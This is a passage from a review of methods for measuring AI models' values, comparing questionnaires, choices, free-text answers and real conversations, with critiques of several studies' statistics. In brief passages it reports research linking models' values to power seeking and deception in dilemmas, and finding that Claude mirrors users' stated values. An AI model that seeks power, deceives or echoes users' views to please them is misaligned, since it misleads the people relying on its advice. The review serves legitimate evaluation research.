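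Chawla and colleagues argue that each AI model contains several coherent orderings, perhaps because it learned from millions of people with incompatible values. A statistical model that mixed several orderings often predicted new choices better than one with a single ordering. For the car dilemmas, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

But the same analysis found 4.9 orderings when OLMo 3 7B compared the populations of American cities, which have only one correct order. Several orderings can therefore result from incomplete knowledge, and some of the orderings found in the moral dilemmas may also reflect confusion rather than several sets of values.

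A single ranking can approximate a model's choices well despite such cycles. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models made choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. One ranking for each model and topic predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing, and 89% in the worst case. These models were mostly larger and chose among different things, so both results can be right. Researchers who publish a ranking should report how well it predicts new choices and how common cycles are.

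### Chosen values and other behaviour

Chiu, Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more. The correlation between the models' stated rankings and the rankings inferred from their choices was −.12 for GPT-4o and −.32 for Claude. With 16 values, neither figure is distinguishable from zero, so the stated rankings didn't reliably predict the models' choices, even in reverse. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked but first in their choices. Mahajan and colleagues let models decline to rank abstract values and found that the answer format has a large effect on such figures.

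The rankings inferred from the models' choices were fairly similar across five common contexts, such as healthcare and education. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was .76 for Claude and .69 for GPT-4o. The rankings the models stated agreed less across five wordings of the question, with an alpha of .55 for Claude and .63 for GPT-4o. Chiu, Wang and colleagues conclude that choices are the more reliable measure. That is plausible for Claude, but the difference for GPT-4o is small, and changing the context is a different test from changing the wording.

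They also hope to use values to predict dangerous behaviour. Within the dilemmas, actions that expressed truthfulness were 78% less likely than other actions to involve power seeking, while those that expressed creativity were almost three times as likely to involve it. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned both the value labels and the risk labels to the same actions. Some of the links are also nearly true by definition, such as one between truthfulness and the absence of deception.

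HarmBench is a better test because it covers behaviour that the dilemmas don't include, such as helping with cybercrime. Across 28 models, six of the 16 value ratings correlated significantly with HarmBench scores, where a higher score means a safer model.

| Value | Correlation with HarmBench score |
|---|---|
| Privacy | .51 |
| Truthfulness | .43 |
| Respect | .40 |
| Care | −.48 |
| Learning | −.49 |
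| Sustainability | −.55 |

Testing 16 values should produce about one significant result by chance, so six are unlikely to all be luck. But only sustainability would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests, and only narrowly. Several of the 28 models also come from the same families, such as three sizes of GPT-4.1, so they are not independent. A developer that trains its models to refuse harmful requests may also train them to protect privacy, so both results may reflect the same training. The ratings could still help flag models for closer inspection, but they don't show that a model's values make it dangerous.

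*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares choices with behaviour more directly. It uses models' answers to separate questions to estimate how much weight they give to their own payoff, their partner's payoff, equality and the environment. It then uses these estimates to predict how the models act in the last round of a game, when there is no future to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff, while errors about partners and the environment varied with the game and the model. Even a careful estimate from one set of choices may therefore not carry over to another.

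### Replies to realistic messages

Most users ask a model for advice rather than giving it two labelled actions to choose between, and its values show in its reply. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) collected 104 messages from people's chats with AI models, a Reddit forum and the advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five different replies to each, which gave 520 message-reply pairs.

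Han and colleagues didn't trust anyone to label the replies just by reading them, so they had people rate how closely texts from two earlier collections matched their own thoughts. Only 5% of the items in one collection and 10% in the other appealed to people who held the labelled value. When GPT-4o wrote replies meant to express a particular value, only 11% succeeded.

The labels therefore came from people's own values. 681 people rated how similar replies were to their own thoughts, using the PVQ's six-point scale, and then completed the 21-item PVQ. About 46 people rated each reply. A reply counts as an item for security if its ratings correlate at .30 or more with the raters' security scores.

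Suppose a woman writes that her brother wants to borrow money again, and one reply advises her to keep her savings for emergencies. If Marta and others who value security tend to rate this reply as close to their own thinking, while people who care little about security don't, the reply becomes a security item. These ratings are better evidence that the reply reflects security than a label based on what it seems to express. But a correlation of .30 is weak, so we can't infer much about a person from their rating of one reply.

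Some items probably passed by chance. Han and colleagues calculated 5,200 correlations, one for each pair of reply and value, and 549 were above .30 or below -.30. With 46 raters, a correlation that large occurs by chance about 4% of the time. If no reply were related to any value, about 220 of the 5,200 correlations would still be that large, so up to two fifths of the 549 could be accidental.

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) used data from four fifths of the participants to work out which replies go with which values, then tested the result on the rest, rotating until everyone had been in the test group. People in the test group gave higher ratings to the replies that matched their own PVQ profiles. The items as a set therefore carry information about people's values, even if some individual items don't.

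None of this shows that the items measure the same thing in a model. The correlation describes differences between people, and it could arise indirectly. For example, older people tend to value security more and may also prefer cautious, formal prose. A reply in that style would then qualify as a security item, but a model may choose it only for its style.

Han and colleagues also rely on self-reports, although they use realistic situations. They asked each of 44 models to rate how similar a reply was to its "own thoughts". Models scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction, and low on power, achievement and tradition. Internal consistency (alpha) ranged from .76 to .96, but response bias alone can produce such values. The models may also have favored the replies that sound most responsible.

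Song and colleagues measured values without self-report. For eight open models, they calculated the probability that each model would write each ready-made reply to the message, then averaged the log probabilities for each value. To check that the ready-made replies were plausible, they had each model write ten replies of its own and ranked these together with the five ready-made ones by probability. The most probable ready-made reply typically ranked fourth.

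The resulting order of the values correlated at only about .3 with the same models' PVQ results. Replies that expressed the same value for people also no longer scored alike. Schwartz's values may not organise what these models write, or the probabilities may mostly reflect phrasing, since a model can assign a sentence a low probability for many reasons unrelated to values. Averaging the probability per word fragment, which stops long replies from scoring lower just for their length, didn't remove the disagreement with the questionnaires.

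### Values in real conversations

Developers can use records of their models' real conversations instead of invented tasks. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) sampled 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They kept the 308,210 in which the reply required judgment and not just facts. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude read the conversations and list the values in each reply. They counted as a value any consideration about what is good or right that seemed to shape the reply. If a user complains about a job that doesn't suit them and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

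This produced 3,307 values. Huang and colleagues grouped them into 266 clusters, then 26, and finally five: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge and truth), social, protective and personal. Practical and epistemic values made up more than half of all mentions.

| Value | Conversations in which Claude expressed it | Conversations in which the user stated it |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% | At most 1.0% |
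| Professionalism | 22.9% | 1.5% |
| Transparency | 17.4% | At most 1.0% |
| Clarity | 16.6% | 2.2% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% | 1.5% |
| Efficiency | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| Authenticity | 6.0% | 3.8% |

The two columns aren't comparable, because Claude listed users' values only when users stated them, but listed its own even when they were implied. Human reviewers judged that the extracted values fitted the conversation 98.8% of the time, but as with AIRiskDilemmas, a value can fit without being the one that mattered most.

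How often a value appears also doesn't show how important it is to the model. Helpfulness appears often because people constantly ask for help, and in most conversations the model gives up nothing by helping. A model might give up almost anything to avoid harming a child, yet rarely be in a situation that shows this. The most informative conversations may be the 3.0% in which Claude strongly resisted what the user wanted, because in those it put one value above another. Harm prevention and intellectual honesty were prominent in these conversations, and Claude tended to state such values openly.

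The bigger difficulty is that users choose the subject, so a model's measured profile can change even when the model hasn't. Requests for relationship advice brought out "healthy boundaries", and questions about disputed historical events brought out "historical accuracy". Suppose a model expresses warmth in 60% of personal conversations and 10% of conversations about code. If half of its conversations are personal and the rest are about code, warmth appears in 35% of the total. If only a tenth are personal, it appears in 15%.

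Claude sometimes mirrors users' values. When it supported a user who had expressed a value, it expressed the same value about 20% of the time, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted. Some of this mirroring comes from the method. Under instructions that *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) later reused, the labelling model looks for places where the AI endorses the user's values and helps the user achieve them. If a user wants a shorter report and Claude shortens it, the labelling model can count "efficiency" as Claude's value even if only the user holds it.

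Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, tries to correct for this. It covers 309,815 conversations, divided equally among three newer models and 20 languages. The researchers merged the 3,307 values into 339 and had Claude mark each one as present or absent. They then adjusted statistically for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, and looked for values that tend to appear together. They found four axes:

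- deference or caution
- warmth or rigour
- depth or brevity
- candour or execution, meaning a polished and confident result

Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution by 0.24 standard deviations and Sonnet 4.6 towards deference by 0.14. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 is more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian, so a user writing in Hindi and one writing in Russian might get different impressions of the same business plan.

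The four axes capture only 15% of the variation that remains after the adjustments. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* describes other limits. Depth and brevity can appear in the same conversation, as can candour and execution, so the ends of these axes aren't true opposites. Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the comparison, assigned all the labels. Anthropic checked for language bias with 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but couldn't rule it out.

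The adjustments can't remove everything that users contribute. Two conversations on the same topic may differ in difficulty or mood, and people may choose Opus for problems where a mistake would be serious, which would call for more caution from any model. Sending every model the same messages would solve this, but the messages couldn't come from private chats. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) does something similar with everyday tasks that might involve values such as charity or environmentalism. The models often differed from people and from each other in the values their results showed.

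### Which values to look for

Like questionnaires, these methods can miss values that aren't on their lists. *Value Portrait* uses Schwartz's ten values, which allows comparison with people. AIRiskDilemmas uses developers' own principles, which suits an auditor checking whether a model follows them.

Huang and colleagues drew their list of values from the conversations. They found a counterpart in it for each of Schwartz's values, but few of the human lists they examined include anything like its "logical coherence". Anthropic used the list to construct new dilemmas that trade off one value against another, such as business success against social equity in advice on pricing. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) used more than 300,000 such scenarios and found that the priorities of twelve leading models differed systematically by developer.

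Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, aimed for a shorter list of values. Psychologists have long built lists of traits and values from dictionaries, assuming that a language has words for whatever matters to its speakers. Ye and colleagues applied this idea to text written by language models. One model extracted statements that express a value, another named the value, and a program removed near-duplicates, keeping the more frequent term.

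They then scored 33 models on these values with Generative Psychometrics for Values, the free-text method described earlier for blogs. Each model answered under 21 prompts that told it to hold particular values, and each pairing of model and prompt counted as one "subject", for a total of 693. Values whose scores rose and fell together across the subjects formed five factors.

| Factor | Typical values | Alpha |
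|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | .96 |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | .92 |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility | .84 |
| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, achievement | .76 |
| Rationality | Objectivity, evidence, logic | .72 |

The 693 subjects, like personas that fill in questionnaires, may differ mainly because of their prompts, so the factors may describe only how models play roles.

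Ye and colleagues compared their list with Schwartz's in three tests. The first measured how well each list explained the correlations between the specific values.

| List | CFI (higher is better) | RMSEA (lower is better) | Correct safety comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| New list, five factors | .68 | .12 | 87% ± 9 |
| Schwartz, four groups | .56 | .10 | 81% ± 15 |
| Schwartz, ten values | .23 | .11 | 74% ± 16 |

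The new list has the best CFI, but .68 is far below the .90 or so that researchers usually expect, and its RMSEA, another measure of fit, is the worst of the three. The new list also had an advantage because Ye and colleagues built it from half of these data and dropped values that didn't fit, whereas a language model assigned the same values to Schwartz's categories by similarity of meaning. The test shows that Schwartz's categories describe these data badly, and that the new ones don't describe them well either.

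In the second test, a simple classifier used the value scores to predict which of two models was safer. The new list predicted this best, but the margins of error overlap widely. Ye and colleagues also measured the values from the models' answers to prompts in the safety benchmark that supplied the safety scores, so refusing to help with a crime would make a model look both responsible and safe. Predicting safety from replies to ordinary questions would be much stronger evidence.

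The third test used each list to train a model towards the values in replies that people prefer. The model trained with the new list scored 2.16 for helpfulness and −1.26 for harmlessness, compared with 2.13 and −1.40 for the one trained with Schwartz's ten values under the same scoring method. Ye and colleagues count both as improvements, but the gain in helpfulness is tiny.

Schwartz's list remains the better choice for comparing a model with Marta or her colleagues, since nobody has shown that the five factors describe people. For comparing models with each other, the new list is a reasonable source of candidate values. Rationality, for instance, could be a value missing from human lists, or just a style that models adopt when asked to be careful. Dilemmas in which a model must choose between the logical answer and something else it favours, such as the user's approval, would help to distinguish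 the two.

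## Whether different measurements of the same AI model agree

Researchers can now profile the same model's values from its questionnaire answers, its choices and its writing. If the profiles agree, an auditor can use whichever is easiest to obtain. Otherwise, each profile describes only how the model responds to one kind of task, and an average of the profiles may not match its responses to any of the tasks.

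### A matrix of values and formats

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a way to check whether different measurements agree. Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and correlate every score with every other. Suppose they score twenty models on security and benevolence, once from ratings and once from free answers. Here are two invented sets of correlations across the models.

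| Scores compared | Supports one profile | Doesn't support one |
|---|---|---|
| Security: rating and free answer | .70 | .25 |
| Benevolence: rating and free answer | .65 | .20 |
| Security rating, benevolence free answer | .10 | .15 |
| Benevolence rating, security free answer | .15 | .20 |
| Security rating, benevolence rating | .25 | .75 |
| Security free answer, benevolence free answer | .20 | .60 |

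Campbell and Fiske require the correlations between measurements of the same value in different formats to be clearly above zero and higher than the correlations between different values, both across formats and within one format. The middle column meets all these conditions. In the right-hand column, the strongest correlations are between different values measured in the same format. Response bias could explain the .75, because a model that tends to give high ratings will rate both values highly. Answer length could explain the .60, because a model that writes long answers may mention more of both values.

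Different formats can agree well and still fail to separate the traits. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applies the matrix to AI models simulating users, with six personality traits and three methods. On one dataset, scores for the same trait correlated at .73 on average, and the correlation was above zero in 99% of 360 tests, but only 68% met all the conditions. On two further datasets, creative imagination and intellectual curiosity were the hardest traits to tell apart.

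In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), two programs that extract psychological profiles from text gave scores for the same trait that correlated at only .06. Their scores for different traits were about as weakly correlated, which the paper counts as a sign that neither program confuses traits. This is weak evidence, though, because the programs barely agreed even when scoring the same trait.

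Most studies of AI values instead rank one model's values in each of two formats and correlate the two rankings. This correlation can be high for every model just because all models rank power last, so it doesn't show that either format can distinguish between models.

### The same situations as ratings, choices and free answers

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, gave open-weight models the same 5,144 situations in several formats. They took the situations from Value Portrait, AIRiskDilemmas, DailyDilemmas and MoralChoice, a collection of short moral dilemmas. They tested 35 configurations, each a model with fixed settings. Twenty used models trained to follow instructions, and fifteen used base models, which are trained only to continue text.

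For the ratings, a model used the PVQ's six options to rate how similar each ready-made response was to its own thoughts, seeing one response at a time. For the choices, it saw two responses and picked one, then saw them again in reverse order. For the free answers, it saw only the situation and wrote what should be done and why.

In a situation involving a possible divorce, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and a support network. When it had to choose between that response and another, it chose the other one regardless of the order in which they were presented. Its own answer recommended getting a divorce lawyer, making a plan and gathering resources.

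Chetvergov and colleagues then checked how often a model chose the response it had rated higher, counting tied ratings as half. They could calculate this for 17 configurations, and all 17 scored above the 50% expected by chance in each of the four collections. Among the ten that also met every reporting criterion, the median was 73%, and the best, Qwen3.6 27B, reached 86%. The other seven fell short because they gave too few usable answers in at least one collection, not because their choices contradicted their ratings.

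Of the 18 configurations without enough data, 14 were base models, most of which couldn't follow the required answer format. The result therefore applies to models that follow instructions, and even these models often chose the response they had rated lower.

All 18 configurations with enough data on position were also sensitive to the order of the options. The share of choices for option A ranged from 39% to 66%. Researchers who show each pair only once could mistake this effect for a preference between values.

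To compare whole profiles, Chetvergov and colleagues used a language model to score the ready-made responses and the free answers on Schwartz's ten values, then ranked the values within each configuration. They could compare 14 to 23 configurations, depending on the formats.

| Formats compared | Median rank correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rating and choice | .73 | −.38 to .95 |
| Rating and free answer | .43 | −.48 to .66 |
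| Choice and free answer | .50 | .13 to .70 |
| 40-item PVQ and free answer | .04 | −.18 to .46 |

Two unrelated rankings of only ten values will correlate above about .65 or below about −.65 one time in twenty, so a correlation of .43 or .50 is weak evidence about any single model. The evidence across models is stronger because choices and free answers correlated positively in all 23 configurations.

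The .73 correlation overstates how well ratings and choices agree on what is particular to a model. Both profiles come from the same ready-made responses with the same value scores, whereas each free answer is a new text. Many models also rank the values in much the same order. If we rank the values by their average across models, ratings and choices correlate at .83, higher than in the typical model, though this may be partly because averaging removes some noise. Comparing one model's ratings with another model's choices would show how much of the .73 is common to all the models.

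The leading values changed with the format. On average, conformity and benevolence ranked highest in the ratings, self-direction and conformity in the choices, and benevolence and security in the free answers. Universalism ranked second on the questionnaire but ninth in the free answers.

The models were most clearly consistent in a further test, in which Chetvergov and colleagues showed each model its own free answer beside the ready-made responses, again in both orders. On a scale from −1 (always the ready-made response) to +1 (always its own answer), the 17 configurations that met the criteria had a median of +.79, and all of them chose their own answers more often. This could reflect stable priorities, but a model may also favour its own wording, or an answer that fits the situation better than the alternatives. Pairing its answer with a paraphrase that expresses a different value would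 help to separate these explanations.

### Missing evidence about a shared profile

Chetvergov and colleagues decided in advance that they would say a configuration's formats share one value profile only if at least 80% of the data in each of the four collections was usable. Their main scoring method was Generative Psychometrics for Values, the free-text method that Ye and colleagues also used on blogs. It found no value in 46.9% of the free answers, so no configuration met the standard.

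This gap in the evidence doesn't prove that the models are inconsistent. Suppose Marta fills in two questionnaires and half the pages of the second go missing. Nobody could conclude from this that she had contradicted herself. Treating the missing pages as if she had no priorities would make the questionnaires look less consistent than they were, but assuming that the missing half matches the rest would be just as wrong.

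The missing scores probably aren't random either. Chetvergov and colleagues examined eight answers in which the main method found no value and another method found a strong one, and all eight explicitly stated a value. The main method often missed statements about responsibility for the environment, which belong to universalism. That may be one reason universalism ranked so low in the free answers.

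The usable answers show a slight link between the values in the responses a model rates highly and those in its free answers. For each situation, Chetvergov and colleagues compared the two using a similarity measure that runs from −1 to 1. They then repeated the comparison with answers to randomly chosen situations from the same collection. Similarity was higher when the ratings and free answer concerned the same situation in all 18 configurations, but the median difference was only .07.

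A different way of scoring answers could change the profile. Chetvergov and colleagues compared five scoring methods and had three people mark which values were present in each of 200 free-form answers. The last column below gives the chance that a method scores a value higher if most of the people found it in the answer than if they didn't. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Free answers with any value detected | Match with people's judgments |
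|---|---|---|
| Main method | 53% | 59% |
| Same extracted statements, different classifier | 96% | 78% |
| FULCRA, which scores whole answers | 97% | 89% (91 answers) |

The main method measures whether a text supports or opposes a value, which is not quite the same as detecting whether the value is present. FULCRA matches people's judgments best, but it finds several values in nearly every answer and scores the top two almost equally, so its ranking of them is unreliable. People agreed only moderately with each other (kappa = .42), so their judgments aren't a firm standard either.

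Changing only the classifier moved universalism from ninth place to first. A finding that a model "values universalism least after power" therefore depends on the scoring method as well as the model.

### Questionnaires and everyday replies

Song and colleagues avoided having to score new text by measuring the probability that eight open models assigned to ready-made replies. The order of values in the replies correlated at about .3 with the order on the PVQ, well below the .74 correlation between the questionnaire's 40-item and 21-item versions. Some of the agreement between the two versions is unsurprising, since the 21-item PVQ is a shortened version with the same answer scale, but it shows that the questionnaire results weren't just noise.

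Individual models differed widely from the average. The correlation between a model's replies and its answers to the 40-item PVQ was .72 for Qwen 2.5 72B but −.08 for Qwen3 30B. In all eight models, power ranked higher and hedonism lower in the replies than on that questionnaire. The other differences varied between models, so researchers can't use one formula to correct every model's questionnaire scores.

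Song and colleagues suspected that models recognise what a questionnaire item is about and answer accordingly. They showed models each item with the definition of a value or trait and asked whether the item measured it. On a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false matches, models averaged .69 for the 40-item PVQ but only .09 for the everyday replies.

They then rewrote the items of two questionnaires to make their subject less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. In the personality questionnaire, the share of variation in a model's answers explained by the trait an item measured fell from 49% to 24%. For the PVQ, the share fell from 53% to 43%, and only five of the eight models showed a drop. The explanation therefore has good support for personality and weaker support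 for values.

Instruction training seems to strengthen the effect. Song and colleagues compared four base models with versions trained to follow instructions. On the original PVQ items, the share of variation explained by the value rose from 42% to 61% after training, but on the rewritten items it stayed at 45%. Instruction training may teach a model which answer goes with a value it can recognise, without making that value more important in its replies.

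In the everyday replies, the value associated with each reply explained about 4% of the variation in probability, no more than random grouping would. But even people's ratings of the same replies showed little grouping by value (8%, against 2% for random groups). The replies are therefore a crude measure and could miss a weak tendency in the models.

The models' replies also failed to change as expected when the models took on a role. Song and colleagues told models to answer as, for example, a right-wing person or someone over 80, and compared the shifts in their values with real group differences in the European Social Survey. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation, agreement with the survey averaged .60 for shifts on the 40-item PVQ and −.03 for shifts in the replies. A developer who checked a persona with a questionnaire could wrongly conclude that the assistant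 would also advise people as that persona.

### Stated values and actions

Human values predict single acts only weakly, so some gap between a model's stated values and its actions is unsurprising. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows the distinction between stated and revealed preferences from economics. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives in answer to general questions, while its revealed preferences appear in its decisions in concrete cases.

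Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared models' stated values with the actions they chose, using 56 of Schwartz's values in 132 settings. Each setting combined a country with a topic such as health or religion. They asked each model whether it agreed with a value in that setting, then had it choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. For health in Nigeria, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with social power but chose the action that expressed it.

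Shen and colleagues' main measure of agreement, the F1 score, ranged from .18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to .56 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is perfect. These scores make the disagreement look larger than it is, since GPT-4o-mini's statement and action conflicted in only 15% of 7,392 cases. As the answers were coded, F1 leaves out every case in which a model both endorsed a value and acted on it. Leaving these cases out makes some sense, because a model that endorses almost everything will match itself most of the time, but it means the low score mainly shows that a model's rejections of values don't reliably predict its choices. The models also chose their actions from descriptions, so the test compares two kinds of answer and doesn't measure what a model does for a user.

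Human questionnaires may be poorly suited to AI models, which could account for part of the gap. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tests this with items about AI behaviors, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers. People rated samples of the models' replies on the same traits. The models' self-descriptions and the human ratings correlated at .09 on average, although the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of .55 to .78. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it as much more guarded. Only verbosity showed a moderate correlation (.40), and with 25 models even that could be due to chance.

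These are behavioural traits rather than values, but the study is also a reason for caution about using AI judges to check any self-description. On responsiveness, which covers adapting to users and engaging with them, the models' self-descriptions correlated at .53 with AI judges' ratings and at .18 with people's ratings. If that difference holds up in a larger sample, checking the questionnaire against AI judges alone would make it look better than it is.

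*AgentHabit* (2026) finds that 14 models' reports of their typical behaviour only partly match what they do in everyday tasks. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) finds a gap between models' stated values and the dialogue they write in 4,941 scenarios, even when they reason explicitly first. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue reduced this gap more reliably than intervening in the reasoning.

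Mahajan and colleagues found that the size of the gap can depend heavily on the answer options. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose every time, its stated ranking correlated at about .2 with the ranking inferred from its choices in AIRiskDilemmas. The correlation rose to about .7 when the model could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, probably because only its firmer preferences counted. Allowing the same options in the dilemmas pushed the correlation close to zero or below for many models, because they declined to choose so often that little was left to rank.

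The researcher's decision to discard neutral answers affects the result as much as the model does. A correlation near zero may come from a model that gives conflicting answers or from one that gives mostly neutral answers. Reporting how often the model answered neutrally would distinguish the two.

Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking of values as instructions before the dilemmas. This often made the model's choices match the ranking less well, including for every Claude model tested. A list of sixteen ranked values may be too abstract to settle a specific case, and a developer can't assume that a model will act on a profile just because it is in the prompt.

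### Rank order and score levels

A model's profile may change with the test conditions even when the format stays the same. *GYROval* measures this for twenty models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, using 225 scenarios, one of them a duplicate. Each scenario offers two legitimate courses of action. Half concern sacred versus secular values and half concern obedient versus emancipative values, axes adapted from Inglehart and Welzel. A model's score is the share of its choices that are secular or emancipative.

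The scenarios cover seven topics and four roles, in which the model advises someone, acts as an agent, chooses on a person's behalf or judges another person's behaviour. Eleven models also took the test in a Russian translation and repeated the English version at a different temperature.

The study uses Kendall's *W* to measure whether the models keep the same order. Suppose three models have these ranks in the four roles.

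| Model | Adviser | Agent | Chooser | Judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 11 |

If the roles produced unrelated orders, the totals would tend to be similar, and if they all produced the same order, the totals would be as far apart as possible. Without ties, the formula is

W = 12*S* ÷ [*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)]

Here *m* is the number of roles, *n* is the number of models, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total. The average total is 8, so *S* = 9 + 0 + 9 = 18 and *W* = 216 ÷ 384 = .56. *W* would be 1 if the models came in the same order in every role.

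Random orders give an average *W* of 1/*m*, which is .25 for four roles but .50 for two languages. To make the results comparable, we can convert *W* into the average rank correlation between pairs of conditions, (*mW* − 1) ÷ (*m* − 1).

| What changes | *W* by chance | *W*, emancipative axis | *W*, secular axis | Average correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | .25 | .740 | .510 | .65 and .35 |
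| Topic | .14 | .651 | .497 | .59 and .41 |
| Language | .50 | .951 | .895 | .90 and .79 |
| Temperature | .50 | .983 | .994 | .97 and .99 |

All of these are higher than chance can plausibly explain. The order stays largely the same when the language or temperature changes, but only partly when the role changes. Some reordering across roles is unavoidable because each role has its own scenarios. Mixing scenarios between roles suggests that even perfectly stable models would average correlations of only .80 and .56, so the observed .65 and .35 are closer to perfect stability than they appear.

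Models near the top and bottom of the ranking changed position least across roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was first or second in every role on both axes. Among models in the middle, T-Lite ranged from 4th to 19th on the emancipative axis, and gpt-oss-120b ranged from 4th to 18th on the secular axis.

The models' scores were much less stable than their ranking, which would stay the same if every model's score moved by the same amount. Averaged over all models and both axes, the share of secular or emancipative choices was 57% when models acted as agents and 80% when they judged someone else's behaviour. Topics made nearly as much difference, from 55% for science to 76% for family. A score of 70% therefore has no clear meaning unless the report also gives the mix of roles and topics.

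Some models' scores changed much more between roles than others'. On the emancipative axis, DeepSeek v3.2's scores in the four roles stayed within 7 percentage points of each other, while GigaChat 2 Max's varied by 46. On this axis, a profile based on advice questions might describe fairly well how DeepSeek behaves as an agent, but it would describe GigaChat poorly.

The order of the options raises a more serious doubt about the rankings, because the main test never reversed it. A check of the wording could identify the secular or emancipative option in 141 scenarios, and that option came second in 129 of them. A model that favours the second option would therefore look secular and emancipative in every role, and its rank would be stable because of the order of the options rather than its values. In Chetvergov and colleagues' study, the share of choices going to one position varied by 27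 percentage points between models, nearly as much as the 29-point gap between the highest and lowest overall scores in *GYROval*.

Chetvergov and colleagues tested mostly smaller models. A pilot for *GYROval* found no large order effects, though no record survives of the pilot's size or the models it used. Position bias also can't easily explain why the order was less stable on one axis than on the other. Still, running the scenarios again in reverse order would be the obvious way to check for position bias.

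If the rankings pass that check, some claims about these models would be safe and others would not.

| Claim | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes more emancipative choices than GPT-5 in these scenarios | Yes, in all four roles |
| The model in 10th place is more secular than the one in 11th | No, because middle ranks change too much |
| A model is "70% emancipative" | Only for this mix of roles and topics |
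| A model is more secular than the average Swede | No |

The last claim is unsupported because no people have answered the scenarios. A model's score is a share of choices, while a country's position on the cultural map is a weighted sum of survey answers, so the numbers aren't in the same units. We also don't know whether people who choose the secular option in these scenarios give secular answers in the World Values Survey. Giving both to the same people could settle that, and would show whether their ranking changes as much between roles as the models' ranking does.

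## Tests a profile should pass before it guides an AI system

No profile is valid for every purpose, so a developer should start with a specific claim, such as "advice based on this profile suits Marta better than advice without it". The developer should then check each step that leads to the claim, because strong evidence for one step doesn't make up for missing evidence for another. Marta's answers have to reflect her priorities, those priorities have to matter in the decisions she asks about, and the assistant has to change its advice in the right way because of them.

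| Use | What has to be true | Best evidence | Not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting an assistant to one user | The profile improves advice to this person | Their later choices and corrections | Accurate averages for people like them |
| Representing a population | The answers match those of a named population and its subgroups | A good sample of that population | Many different simulated people |
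| Auditing a model before release | The model acts on the measured priorities where people will use it | Its behaviour in new, realistic tasks | Its answers about itself |

To represent a population, researchers first have to decide whose judgments count. For questions about elderly care, the reference group could be all adults, people who look after a relative, or people over 80, and these groups might answer very differently. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works available by October 2026, recommends that researchers name this group and say what the system should do with disagreement. The system could present the range of views people hold, follow one stated perspective, or give each answer in proportion to how common it is in the group.

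A system can do one of these well and still fail at another. In the survey's example, 70%, 20% and 10% of a group choose three answers, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The model misplaces only a tenth of the answers, but it omits a view that one person in ten holds. Only 29 of the 70 works specified both an aim and a suitable human reference group. None of those 29 tested whether a model covers the range of views within particular countries or subgroups.

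Each stage of an auditor's automated test can introduce errors. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives an example in which the tasks lose 30% of what the test should measure, the simulated users lose 20% and the scoring loses 25%, which leaves at most .70 × .80 × .75 = 42%. Caban offers this calculation as a rule of thumb, and it assumes that the losses are independent.

Caban also proposes minimum levels of agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha: .67 for exploratory work, .70 for safety and fairness scores, and .80 for scores used to decide whether a model may be released. These cut-offs, like all the thresholds suggested below, are judgments about how much error is tolerable.

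### A profile for advice about an ageing parent

Suppose Marta's father, who is 82 and lives alone, has fallen twice this winter. She asks an assistant whether he should stay at home with paid carers, move in with her or go into a care home. The assistant has her PVQ profile, with benevolence first, self-direction close behind, security in the middle and power last. The developer wants to use the profile to decide which options the assistant explains first and which consequences it stresses.

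Marta's profile leaves out much of what is at stake. It has no score for tradition, which might include a duty to look after one's parents, or for fairness between her and her brother. Her high score for self-direction means she wants to make her own decisions, but an assistant could easily misread it as meaning she wants her father to make his own.

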